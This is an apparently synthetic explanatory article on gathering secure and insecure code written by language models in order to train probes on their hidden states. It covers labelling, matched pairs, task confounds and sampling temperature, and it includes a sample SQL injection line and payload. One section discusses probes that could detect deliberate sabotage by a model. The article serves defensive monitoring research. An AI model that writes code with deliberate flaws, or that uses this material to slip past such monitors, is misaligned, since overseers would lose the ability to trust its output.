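# Getting enough insecure code from a language model to train probes on it

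## What a probe for insecure code measures, and why its training examples are hard to get

Large language models write a growing share of the world's software, and some of that code does what the user asked but leaves an opening for an attacker. Researchers want to know whether a model internally represents such a flaw as it writes the code. Asking the model is unreliable, so they examine its internal activity instead, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict whether a program is secure or insecure from the numbers the model computes while processing it.

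Training a probe takes many secure and insecure programs, and if researchers want to study code the model writes, the model must have written them. The model may write few insecure programs, or write them for only a few tasks. To get more, researchers can sample many answers to the same request, make the sampling more random, change the prompt, write the first lines of the code themselves, or alter the model. Each method also changes what researchers can conclude from the probe.

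### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state (or activation). It computes this vector from the same token's vector in the previous layer and information from other tokens. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) writes the hidden state as h, with one index for the layer and one for the token. In Code Llama, one of the models the paper studies, a hidden state has 4,096 entries. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, so any information it uses to choose the next piece of code must pass through these vectors.

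A linear probe takes one hidden state h and computes

score = w·h + b

Here w·h multiplies each entry of h by its own weight and adds up the products, and b shifts the total up or down to give the score. A logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, which researchers treat as the probability that the code is insecure. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) uses two rows of weights, one for each class, which is equivalent because the difference between the rows serves as w. With only 50 to 150 training examples for each type of weakness, the paper's probes classified 69 to 82% of functions correctly across three sizes of one model. Prompting the same models for a yes or no gave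 40 to 51% accuracy.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a large classifier could use basic information about a program to compute something that the language model never computed. A linear probe succeeds only if the information already lies along some direction in the hidden state. Even then, the result is a correlation, because the model may not use the direction that separates the two classes when it picks its next token.

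The standard measure of a probe's success is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen insecure example higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. Computing the AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and the result doesn't depend on the ratio of secure to insecure examples, but the estimate is noisy if the test set has only a dozen insecure programs.

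Many papers report a similar-looking measure, the paired win-rate, which is the share of cases in which the probe scores a vulnerable function above its repaired version. The win-rate and the AUC can differ widely. Suppose a probe scores one function 1.0 when secure and 1.3 when insecure, and another function 5.0 and 5.3. The win-rate is 100%. But the first function's insecure version, at 1.3, scores below the second one's secure version, at 5.0, so one of the four comparisons between an insecure and a secure version is wrong, and the AUC is 0.75. With a hundred functions spaced out like this, the AUC would be 0.505, close to guessing, and the win-rate would still be 100%.

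Real models show a milder form of this. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden states of eight models on C functions from before and after security fixes. In 87 to 88% of pairs, the vulnerable version was further along a single direction than the repaired version, at almost every layer they measured. But when classifying single functions, their best probe reached an AUC of 0.648. Some of that gap may come from their method, since they computed the direction from raw hidden states but trained the probe on states compressed to 50 dimensions. Most of it probably arises, as they believe, because functions differ from one another far more than a function differs from its repaired version.

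### Where the hidden state comes from

Researchers mostly take the hidden state from one of two places, and the choice limits what a probe can find.

One place to probe is the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request but written nothing. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, recorded the hidden state at that token for 444 programming problems and trained a probe to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The probe's AUC was 0.881, but for correctness rather than security. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, used the same position to predict security. Their classifiers averaged an AUC of 0.753 for weaknesses in which the code omits a check on its input, and 0.674 for those that depend on one local choice,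 such as using a weak hash function.

In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. All completions sampled from one prompt therefore have the same hidden state at the last prompt token, whether they turn out secure or insecure. A probe at that position can separate prompts that tend to produce flaws from prompts that do not, but it cannot identify which of two answers to the same prompt contains the flaw.

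The other place to read hidden states is the code itself, where there is one per token and the researcher has to combine them. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) averages over all tokens of the model's response. In their main comparison, Bui and colleagues use the final token of the answer because all the others precede it. Averaging may lose a good deal of information. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and found that accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower with a plain average. They take this to mean that the evidence of a vulnerability is in a few tokens, which seems right, since a vulnerability is often one wrong call in an otherwise ordinary function.

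Researchers can compute these vectors after the model has written the program. A hidden state depends only on the text so far, so running the stored program back through the same model after its original prompt gives the same vectors, apart from rounding. This method, called re-reading or teacher forcing, works on any text, including code the model didn't write. If the prompt and code tokens are the same, the hidden states are the same whether the model generated the code or a person typed it.

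### Insecure code, broken code and the labels

An insecure completion does the task and contains a vulnerability. Take a request for a function that looks up a user by name in a database. Two possible answers differ in one line:

```python
# insecure: joins strings to build the query
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# secure: passes the name as a parameter
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
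```

For a name such as Alice, both lines return the right row. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the first quotation mark ends the string early in the first version, the condition becomes true for every row, and the query returns the whole table. The second version treats the same input as a name that matches nobody. The weakness in the first version is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of software weakness types.

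A third answer might misspell the table name and crash. Such broken code belongs in neither class. The distinction matters for probes because a model may represent quite strongly that code will not run. Sternfeld and colleagues fitted one set of probes to whether the code worked, and another to whether it both worked and was secure. The second set puts broken programs in the same class as insecure ones, so those probes may partly detect whether code is broken.

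Labelling each program as secure or insecure is a separate problem, and labelling errors carry over into the probe. The easiest method is to use a static analyser, a program that searches source code for known insecure patterns without running it. Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, measured how much such tools miss. They gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 130 Python prompts covering 75 weakness types. The analyser CodeQL found the weakness that each prompt targeted in 18.46% of the answers, and another analyser, Bandit, found it in 10.77%. The researchers found it in 73.84% when they inspected the code by hand.

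CodeQL flagged 24 programs as insecure, while manual inspection found 96. Using CodeQL's results as labels would mark the other 106 programs "secure". If all 24 of its hits were real, 72 of those 106, about two thirds, would be insecure. A probe trained on these labels would mostly learn which flaws CodeQL has a rule for.

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a CodeQL rule that looks for faulty checks on web addresses by searching for particular Python operations, such as `startswith`. The rule misses slightly different code with the same flaw, and it also flags a secure version. Such tools do worse still on functions that come in vulnerable and repaired pairs. Lbath and Amini ran three analysers on pairs like these, and each was right about 51% of the time, close to chance.

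Manual review catches more, but it is slow and can also be wrong. Siddiq and Santos checked only for the weakness each prompt targeted and did not require the code to work. Some researchers now use another language model for part of the review. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether code is functionally correct, ignoring security failures, and the model's judgements matched a human labeller's on 467 of 500 programs.

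The remaining method is to run the code on an attack input and check the result. CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, does this for 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 weakness types. Each task has functional tests, which check that the program returns the right output for ordinary input. Separate security tests check for the bad outcome that the weakness would allow under attack, such as the program hanging on a crafted input, reading memory outside its bounds, or letting an injected query change the data. Each task also comes with a secure solution that passes all the tests and at least one insecure solution that passes the functional tests but fails on security. These solutions prove that the task can be completed both with and without the intended weakness. The prompts never mention security, so they resemble requests from a user who has not thought about it.

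Testing each program for both function and security sorts completions into the classes a probe needs and sets broken code aside. A program that does nothing would pass a benchmark with only security tests, but it fails the functional tests. The labels are still imperfect, because each security test covers only the weakness its task targets and the attack inputs its designer thought of, so a program can pass and still be vulnerable in another way. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about functional tests and describes code that passes them as functionally plausible instead of correct. It also notes that several weakness types have only one or two tasks. This is a serious limit for probes, because with one task per weakness nobody can tell whether a probe detects the weakness or the task.

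### What human-written pairs can settle

Public repositories can make up for any shortage of examples, because they contain thousands of security fixes, and each fix supplies a vulnerable function and a repaired one. PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions, has 3,789 such pairs in its training set alone, and re-reading works on all of them.

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) probably gives the cleanest test of how well such probes generalize. Wiryadi trained one linear probe for each of five models on pairs of Python functions covering four weakness types. On held-out functions from the same collection, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.85. A harder test used 147 real disclosed vulnerabilities, none of them of a type in the training data. The probes ranked the vulnerable function above its fix in 61 to 67% of cases, which is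 modest but above chance for every model. The models' written verdicts were much less useful, because a model asked whether the code was vulnerable usually gave the same answer for both versions.

Lbath and Amini's system, REVA, has more to work with. It places the function in a prompt together with a description of the project, static-analysis findings and related code, and its probe combines four layers. On PrimeVul's test pairs it labels 60.0% of functions correctly with its best single model. For about three pairs in four it gives both versions the same label, which fits the overlap that Melo and colleagues describe. (The 60% and Wiryadi's 61 to 67% are not comparable. One is accuracy on single functions, the other a paired win-rate.)

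These results are decent evidence that models represent something about vulnerability in code they are given. They don't show what happens when a model writes a vulnerability itself, and more human-written pairs would not help show that.

One reason is that a person wrote the flaw and the model only processed it afterwards, so the model made no choice. There is no reason to expect any activity that would lead up to a flaw in the model's own writing, because the model may have been going to write something else at the line that introduces the flaw.

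A probe trained on human code could also use a line's low probability under the model as a stand-in for insecurity. For example, a model that would normally pass a name as a parameter assigns low probability to a line that joins strings, and its hidden states may reflect this when it processes such a line in human code. In the model's own insecure completions, the flawed line is usually one to which the model assigned high probability, so this signal would disappear or even reverse. Neither Wiryadi nor Lbath and Amini test for this.

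The setting also differs, because Wiryadi's models review other people's code. The proposed use of the probe is also review, with an open model checking the output of a closed coding agent. Wiryadi leaves testing the probe on agent-written code to future work.

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, apply the method to code generation. They average the hidden states for each class in handcrafted pairs of secure and insecure code, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction for security. As the model writes, they measure how far the hidden state of each new token points along that direction. They conclude that models are often aware of vulnerabilities while generating insecure code. The experiment improves on tests with human-written pairs because it uses the model's own output, but "aware" is a strong word for the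 result. If the hidden state shifts only once the string-joining has begun, it reflects a flaw in the text so far, much as it would in anyone's code. An earlier shift would be stronger evidence of awareness, but neither would show that the model meant to write the flaw.

### Four things a successful probe may have learned

A high AUC is compatible with at least four explanations, and they have very different implications.

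The probe may have found a **recognition signal**, which is activity that reflects a flaw already present in the text. The human-written pairs can be used to detect this signal. It should appear at or after the flawed tokens, regardless of who wrote the code. Someone building a review tool needs only this signal.

A **forecast signal** is activity that predicts a flaw the model has not yet written. A probe that works from the last token of the prompt must rely on a forecast signal or an artefact, because the model has not written any code yet. A hidden state that encodes "this task parses files in C" can predict vulnerabilities if such tasks often lead to vulnerable code, even if it doesn't represent security.

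An **intent signal** would distinguish a model that aims to write a flaw from one that overlooks it. It matters most to anyone worried about deliberate sabotage, and it is the hardest signal to isolate because the two cases can produce identical code. Labels from CodeQL or CWEval describe the program, so a probe trained only on them gets no information about intent. A researcher would need examples of the same flaw written on purpose and by oversight, with independent evidence of which was which. Ordinary prompts presumably yield mostly oversights. When a prompt asks for a vulnerability, the model writes the flaw to comply, but the probe may simply detect the request in the context.

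The last possibility is that the probe measures a **collection artefact**, which is any difference between the classes that comes from how the researcher gathered the examples. In Di Cicco's study, prompt length alone predicted whether the code would pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.657, so the probe could have been measuring length. When Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every entry of the hidden state and retrained the probe, its AUC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842. The study did not remove the effects of topic, difficulty or programming language, so the probe could still have been measuring any of these.

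Topic is the most likely confound. Melo and colleagues found that hidden states separated vulnerable from secure code with an AUC of at most 0.648, while the same hidden states separated one weakness type from another with a median AUC of 0.877. A program's topic is much easier to detect than its security. If the insecure examples come mostly from one set of tasks and the secure ones from another, a probe will learn to separate the tasks first, and its AUC will be high even if it hasn't learned to detect insecure code.

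### Why the insecure examples run short

Natural examples, meaning insecure completions that an unmodified model writes for an ordinary prompt, tend to be lopsided in this way. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest flagship models write working but insecure code in 13 to 28% of single attempts on CWEval, and the flaws cluster. Across their 32 models, 80% of the working Python programs that load untrusted data were insecure and none of the JavaScript ones were, so a probe could score very well on that weakness by detecting Python.

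Researchers who study correctness can collect training examples more easily. Bui and colleagues sampled ten solutions per task and got 13,863 failing programs and 3,467 passing ones from one model on one benchmark. When one class is rare, the work can stop altogether. Di Cicco also wanted to know whether hidden states change in a characteristic way when a model repairs its own failed code, but only 14 first repairs succeeded, too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions. For the same reason, Sternfeld and colleagues trained no probe where fewer than 10% of their altered prompts changed the label.

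The best data for a probe on code tokens would be matched pairs, each containing a secure and an insecure completion of the same prompt by the same model under the same settings. Both completions then have the same task, language and prompt length, though the code may still differ in length and style. Such pairs exist only for prompts on which the model sometimes writes secure code and sometimes insecure code. If the model never writes insecure code, the researcher has to elicit insecure examples by changing the sampling, the prompt, the opening code or the model. If the change is made only for the insecure class, it also distinguishes the two classes, and the probe can learn to detect the change.

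## Sampling many completions of the same task

The simplest way to get more insecure code from a model is to give it the same request many times. The software samples each token from the model's probabilities, so repeated runs produce different programs. Some may contain a flaw that others lack. The researcher changes neither the prompt nor the model, so every insecure completion is a natural example.

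### How often current models write insecure code

The most thorough figures come from Santos de Moura and colleagues, who sampled 100 completions of each of the 119 CWEval tasks from each of 32 models in seven families. This produced 380,800 programs, with test results for both function and security. They set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0.8 for every model except GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which accept only 1.

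They use two measures. The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that pass the functional tests minus the share that pass both the functional and the security tests. With one attempt per task, this is the share of all samples that work but are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate leaves out broken code. If F programs pass the functional tests and B pass both sets,

conditional vulnerability rate = (F − B) / F

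Suppose 80 of 100 samples work and 60 of those are also secure. The gap is 0.20 and the conditional vulnerability rate is 0.25. Someone planning a probe can use the gap to estimate how many insecure programs a batch will yield, and the conditional rate to estimate the class balance after removing broken code.

Among the newest flagship models in the study, the gap at one attempt runs from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o, released two years before GPT-5.6 Sol, had a gap of 0.30, so the yield from OpenAI's flagships has more than halved. Even so, a gap of 0.13 means about 1,500 insecure programs among one model's 11,900 samples, and Yu and colleagues trained their probes on only 50 to 150 examples per weakness type. Sampling is also cheap. The team queried eight proprietary models on a budget of $600, which is less than a cent per program. (Proprietary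 models don't expose their hidden states, though, so a probe would need one of the 20 open-weight models in the study.)

The uneven distribution of insecure programs is therefore a bigger problem than their total number. On tasks that test for log injection (CWE-117) and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), nearly all working programs are insecure, in almost every model and in all five languages. In log injection, a program writes user input to a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. In HTTP response splitting, it makes the same mistake in the header of a web response. Other weaknesses depend on the language. When a task involves checking a signed token (CWE-347), 73% of the working Go programs are insecure but only 4% of the Python ones, because the Python library refuses to decode a token unless the code names an algorithm. Still others depend on the model.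 For cross-site scripting (CWE-79), where a program puts unescaped input into a web page, the rate of insecure programs fell to zero for OpenAI's flagship models but stayed at the maximum for Qwen's models.

A matched pair needs a secure and an insecure program from the same model, so rates pooled over many models can make a task look more useful than it is. In the Python tasks that load untrusted data, the prompt imports an unsafe loader. About four in five working programs use it and are insecure, while the rest call `yaml.safe_load` and are secure. The single function call separating the classes would be ideal for matched pairs, but on this weakness DeepSeek's newest models wrote insecure code almost every time, and Google's earliest compact model never did.

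The study contains indirect evidence that single models write both secure and insecure working programs for some tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues also compute the gap for 50 attempts, which is the expected share of tasks where 50 samples include a working program but no secure one. If a model's working programs for each task were either all secure or all insecure, this gap would be at least as large as the gap at one attempt, because extra attempts would only make the model more likely to write a working program for the all-insecure tasks. The gap is smaller for the newest flagship in every family, so each of these models must write both kinds of program for some tasks.

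### How many samples a task needs

Suppose a share p of a model's working completions for some task are insecure. Each draw is secure with probability 1 − p, so n draws are all secure with probability (1 − p)^n, and

P(at least one insecure completion) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A matched pair needs at least one completion of each class. The researcher fails to get one if all n are secure or all n are insecure, so

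P(both classes) = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

The table gives the number of working completions needed for a 95% chance of each result.

| Insecure share p | At least one insecure | Both classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 59 |
| 13% | 22 | 22 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 80% | 2 | 14 |
| 95% | 1 | 59 |
| 99% | 1 | 299 |

For a rare flaw, the number is roughly 3/p. The last column is symmetrical because a task that yields insecure code 99% of the time provides as few pairs as one that yields it 1% of the time. If half of the completions are broken, all these numbers double.

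The figure of 22 samples applies to a task for which the model writes insecure code 13% of the time. A model with an overall gap of 0.13 may have few such tasks. At the extreme, it would write insecure code every time for about 15 of the 119 tasks and never for the others, and no amount of sampling would produce a pair.

Small samples can also make a rare flaw look impossible. A model that writes insecure code for a task 26% of the time will still produce ten secure completions in a row about 5% of the time. A model with a 3% insecure rate has about the same chance of producing 100 secure completions in a row. Bui and colleagues, like several others, drew ten completions per task, which is enough to find tasks with mixed results but too few to conclude that a model never makes a particular mistake.

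Collecting examples of a flaw takes proportionally more samples the rarer it is. At p = 1%, getting 100 insecure programs takes about 10,000 samples. Labelling errors also matter more when the flaw is rare. If a static analyser wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 secure programs, it adds 99 false examples to the 100 real ones, so about half of the programs labelled insecure are actually secure. Tests that run an attack should produce fewer false positives.

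Insecure code is easier to collect from smaller and older open models. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) drew ten completions per task from six open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Each model wrote 1,210 programs for SecurityEval prompts, of which 328 to 728 were insecure, and 250 for CWEval, of which 25 to 82 were insecure. These counts come from static analysers and include code that may not work, so they are not comparable with the gaps above. They do show that researchers who are free to choose the model can collect enough insecure code.

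### When the probe learns the task

A probe trained on many samples can still be useless. Suppose a model writes insecure code in 95 of 100 samples for a logging task and in 5 of 100 for a signature-checking task. A probe could label 95% of these samples correctly just by distinguishing logging code from signature-checking code, without detecting whether the code is secure.

The probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a random insecure program above a random secure one, with ties counting as half. The insecure program comes from the logging task and the secure one from the signature task, each with probability 0.95, so the probe ranks them correctly in 90.25% of draws. In another 9.5%, both programs come from the same task and their scores tie. The AUC is therefore 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95. Within either task all scores tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

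Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula for correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Applied to code security, it is

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within tasks) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between tasks)

where λ is the share of insecure-secure comparisons in which both programs answer the same task. In the example λ is 9.5%. With 119 tasks that all had the same insecure rate, it would be 1/119, and more than 99% of the pooled AUC would come from comparing programs for different tasks. With one completion per task λ is zero, and the AUC contains no information at all about what separates two answers to the same prompt.

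Bulut then rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts from the first few tokens whether a solution will be correct, and tested it using 128 maths problems with 256 solutions each from one reasoning model. At the fourth token, the probe had a pooled AUC of 0.849, which matched the published result. Only 22 problems had enough correct and incorrect solutions for a test within problems, and there its AUC averaged 0.496, about chance, because it had mostly learned which problems were hard.

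Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a milder version of the same pattern when they scored answers by how certain the model was of its tokens, without a probe. For every combination of five models and four certainty scores, certainty was better at ranking questions by how often the model got them right than at ranking right answers above wrong ones to the same question.

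The problem is easy to miss because the probe does predict the model's mistakes, but a probe with no access to that model may predict them too. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on a different model's. It reports that the outside probes did as well for two of three models on factual questions and for all three on maths, and traces much of this to the models failing on the same questions. Insecure code probably has the same problem. Nearly every model leaves line breaks in its logs, so a probe on one model could predict another model's log injection just by identifying a logging task.

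### Building a dataset from matched pairs

To stop a probe from using the task to predict the label, researchers can take equal numbers of secure and insecure completions from each task. In the invented example, this means five secure and five insecure completions from each of the two tasks. A probe that only identifies the task then has an AUC of 0.5, but 180 of the 200 programs go unused.

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* applied this method to code security by sampling ten completions per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelling them with CodeQL, removing duplicates and pairing secure with insecure completions of the same prompt. This gave 4,260 pairs across five weakness types, with 1,723 for cross-site scripting but only about 400 each for code injection, unsafe data loading and faulty certificate checks. The paper attributes the shortage for code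 injection and unsafe data loading to the model rarely writing vulnerable code when given an ordinary prompt. Probes trained on these pairs classified 71 to 87% of the validation programs correctly.

A dataset with equal numbers of secure and insecure programs can still come mostly from a few tasks. If each task is sampled 100 times, a task that is insecure half the time yields 50 secure-insecure pairs without reusing a program, while a task that is insecure 5% of the time yields five. A cap on pairs per task, such as ten, keeps the probe from mainly learning the flaws typical of one task. Counting programs is also safer than counting pairs, because five secure and five insecure programs can form 25 different pairs from only ten programs.

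Near-duplicates are another reason to distrust a large count. A model may write the same short function dozens of times with different variable names, and the copies add almost no information. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can succeed by memorizing them. Researchers should remove duplicates within each class separately. A program that calls `yaml.load` may be otherwise identical to one that calls `yaml.safe_load`. Such pairs are the most informative, and a filter that compares across classes would delete one program from each.

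Testing the probe on tasks it has never seen gives further protection. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* splits its data 80/20 by pair, so completions of one task can be on both sides. Both classes are equally common in each task, so identifying the task alone doesn't help the probe, but it can learn what the secure answer to that task looks like. The paper also keeps the version of each probe that scored best on the validation set, which raises the accuracy a little. The reported accuracy of 71 to 87% is therefore probably higher than the probes would reach on new tasks.

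Bui and colleagues, who studied correctness, held out whole tasks, and their probes were right 73 to 79% of the time. When they trained on one benchmark and tested on another, accuracy fell to between 56 and 69%. Some of that drop may come from the benchmarks having different proportions of correct and incorrect code, but the drop suggests that unseen tasks from a familiar benchmark are still an easy test. CWEval sets some tasks in several languages, so if the Python version of a file-extraction task is in the training set, the C version should be too.

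Matching secure and insecure completions within each task is still necessary when the test tasks are held out, because a probe that has learned "logging code is insecure" from unbalanced data will do well on a logging task it has never seen. The most informative result is the AUC within each held-out task, averaged over tasks.

Keeping only tasks with mixed results can discard most of the data. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) used only programming tasks on which a model both passed and failed. For Qwen2.5-Coder, with eight attempts per task, 56 of 180 tasks qualified, so 69% were discarded. For DiffuCoder, which writes code by repeatedly revising a partly masked draft, five attempts per task left 19 of 120, so 84% were discarded. The labels were for correctness, where mixed results are probably more common than for security.

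They did not need equal numbers of secure and insecure completions for each task, because they subtracted the task's average hidden state from each completion's hidden state before fitting the probe. This removes what all answers to the task have in common and keeps more of the data than balancing the counts would. It doesn't help with tasks whose completions are all secure or all insecure, since a comparison within a task needs both.

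Discarding tasks may lose more in security research than it did in maths. In Bulut's data, 94% of the failures were on the 22 problems that were kept, so the discarded problems were mostly ones the model nearly always solved. In CWEval, the discarded tasks would include many on log injection and response splitting, which account for a large number of the insecure programs. A probe trained on the remaining tasks would reflect weaknesses that the model shows inconsistently, and its results might not apply to mistakes the model makes every time.

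Requiring working code shrinks the set again. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* labels security and correctness separately, and reports that too few sampled programs were both secure and correct to compute a stable direction for correctness. Its security pairs can therefore include secure code that doesn't work, and a probe trained on them may partly detect broken programs.

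### What can still separate a matched pair

At the last token of the prompt, both members of a matched pair have the same hidden state, so any probe there has an AUC of exactly 0.5 within a task. A probe at this position could still flag requests that tend to lead to insecure code. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a similar probe on trivia questions to predict whether the coming answer would be correct, and it also worked on other sets of factual questions. Sternfeld and colleagues got different hidden states at this position by altering the prompts, so their examples were not matched pairs in this sense.

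The two completions have identical hidden states until their tokens differ. Suppose both begin with the same lines and the same `yaml.`, after which one draw gives `load` and the other `safe_load`. The model computed one set of probabilities, and a random draw determined which program would be secure. At that point, a forecast signal could contain at most the probability of the insecure call.

When completions diverge earlier, a probe has more opportunity to forecast a flaw before it appears. One program might import a validation library or define a helper function several lines before the vulnerable call, and the model's hidden states could then reflect that a flaw has become more or less likely. Completions diverge even earlier when the model writes out its reasoning before the code. If one passage of reasoning mentions checking the input and another doesn't, the hidden states will already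 differ at the first token of code. Once the flaw is in the text, a probe can also distinguish the two completions by recognizing it. To tell forecasting from recognition, researchers need to know where the flaw begins and test the probe on the tokens before it.

Matching programs by task also leaves in place every difference between the programs themselves. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, GPT-4.1 compared the two programs in each pair. Only 6 to 9% of pairs, depending on the weakness, differed by a single focused change, while 22 to 50% were substantial rewrites. If secure programs tend to be longer because they contain an extra check, a probe can succeed by measuring length.

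An experiment on question answering shows that such a difference can account for most of a result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question before either answer has stated its conclusion. In 78% of 237 pairs, the correct answer reached its conclusion later. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, so it seems to have relied largely on timing. Across all the pairs, the probe ranked 71% correctly, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked 76% correctly from the same 48 tokens of text.

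A text classifier is a good baseline for code too. Vu and colleagues tested two classifiers that use only the text of the finished program, and these predicted security with 75 to 86% accuracy across models. The earlier probe by Bui and colleagues, which uses one hidden state, reached 73 to 87%. Vu and colleagues' own probe, which combines hidden states from several layers and four token positions, reached 82 to 91% and beat the text classifiers on every model. This is some evidence that security is easier to predict from hidden states than from text, but it is weaker than it looks because the data were not matched by task and the labels came from static analysers, which themselves search the text for patterns.

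The model's confidence is another baseline, and computing it takes almost no work. On Qwen2.5-Coder's mixed tasks, Miglani and colleagues' probe had an average within-task AUC of 0.677. Ranking the same programs by the probability the model assigned to its own tokens gave 0.703. These results are for correctness, and confidence may predict security less well, since a model can assign high probability to a familiar but unsafe function call.

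Sampling alone provides no evidence of an intent signal, because the labels still describe only the program. If two paired programs differ only because of one random draw, there may be no difference in intent for a probe to detect.

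## Raising the sampling temperature

If a model produces a flaw in one of every hundred samples, a researcher needs hundreds of samples to be fairly sure of seeing it. Raising the sampling temperature can make the flaw more common without changing the prompt or the model. Insecure programs obtained this way count as elicited examples, even though the model assigned every token in them a nonzero probability.

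### How temperature changes a choice

The model converts its last hidden state into a score z for each possible next token, called a logit. At temperature T, the software draws token i with probability

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At temperature T = 1, the software samples tokens using the model's own probabilities. A higher temperature makes these probabilities more equal, and a lower one favours the most likely token, which the software always picks at T = 0. For any T above 0, changing the temperature is equivalent to raising each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

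Suppose the model must choose between two tokens, and the insecure one has a probability of 2% at T = 1. Its odds are 1 to 49, and at temperature T they become 1 to 49^(1/T). At T = 1.5 that is about 1 to 13.4, or 7%. At T = 2 it is 1 to 7, or 12.5%. The last column of the table shows the reverse case, where the insecure token is more likely.

| Temperature | Insecure token at 2% when T = 1 | Insecure token at 98% when T = 1 |
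|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 99.96% |
| 1 | 2% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 93% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

A higher temperature makes code less secure on tasks where the model usually writes secure code, and more secure on tasks where it usually writes insecure code. Both effects can help a researcher who wants matched pairs of secure and insecure programs. For example, on a log-injection task where nearly every program is insecure, a higher temperature produces more of the secure programs needed to complete the pairs.

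Raising the temperature can make an insecure token less likely. With only two possible tokens, it would move each one's probability towards 50% and never past it, but a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and all the unlikely ones gain relative to the likely ones. Suppose that at T = 1 the secure token has a probability of 97%, the insecure one has 2%, and 10,000 tokens that make no sense at that point share the last 1%. At T = 2, the nonsense tokens have 90% between them, the secure token has 9%, and the insecure token has fallen to 1.3%.

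Top-p sampling guards against this by keeping the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p, often 0.95, and discarding the rest. It can also discard the insecure token. If the secure token has a probability of 98%, it reaches 0.95 alone, and the software will never draw the insecure one, however many samples the researcher takes. Most software applies the temperature first, so in the two-token example the insecure token becomes available again only above about T = 1.3, where the secure token drops below 95%. Anyone looking for rare flaws should check the top-p setting before changing the temperature.

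### Why studies disagree about temperature and security

Published results seem to conflict, partly because the studies count different things and partly because their models have different habits.

In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the model Seed-Coder-8B to write more secure code and sampled from it at three temperatures. When they lowered the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 11.77 percentage points. They also report the share of programs that worked, whether or not they were secure, so we can subtract to find the share that worked but were insecure.

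| Temperature | Broken | Working but insecure | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.4% | 5.9% | 80.7% |
| 0.4 | 17.8% | 7.5% | 74.7% |
| 0.8 | 22.4% | 8.7% | 68.9% |

Of the 11.77 points, 8.94 come from fewer broken programs and only 2.83 from fewer insecure ones. Temperature still affects security, since 6.8% of the working programs were insecure at temperature 0.1 and 11.2% at 0.8. That fits the 2% column of the earlier table, because the training had made secure options the likely ones. A model without such training might behave differently.

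Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*. They gave eight models 81 Python prompts at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and measured the share of all programs that compiled and passed static analysis. Before any fine-tuning, this share was higher at temperature 1 than at 0 for all eight models, rising from 36% to 80% for CodeGen2 16B.

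Programs that don't compile count as failures here, so extra syntax errors would lower the score. But a program can compile and pass the analysers without doing its task. This is probably not the main explanation, because a manual review of 200 programs from T = 1 found that 94.5% did what was intended. A more serious worry is that the analysers' rules may miss more flaws at high temperatures, because the code is more varied.

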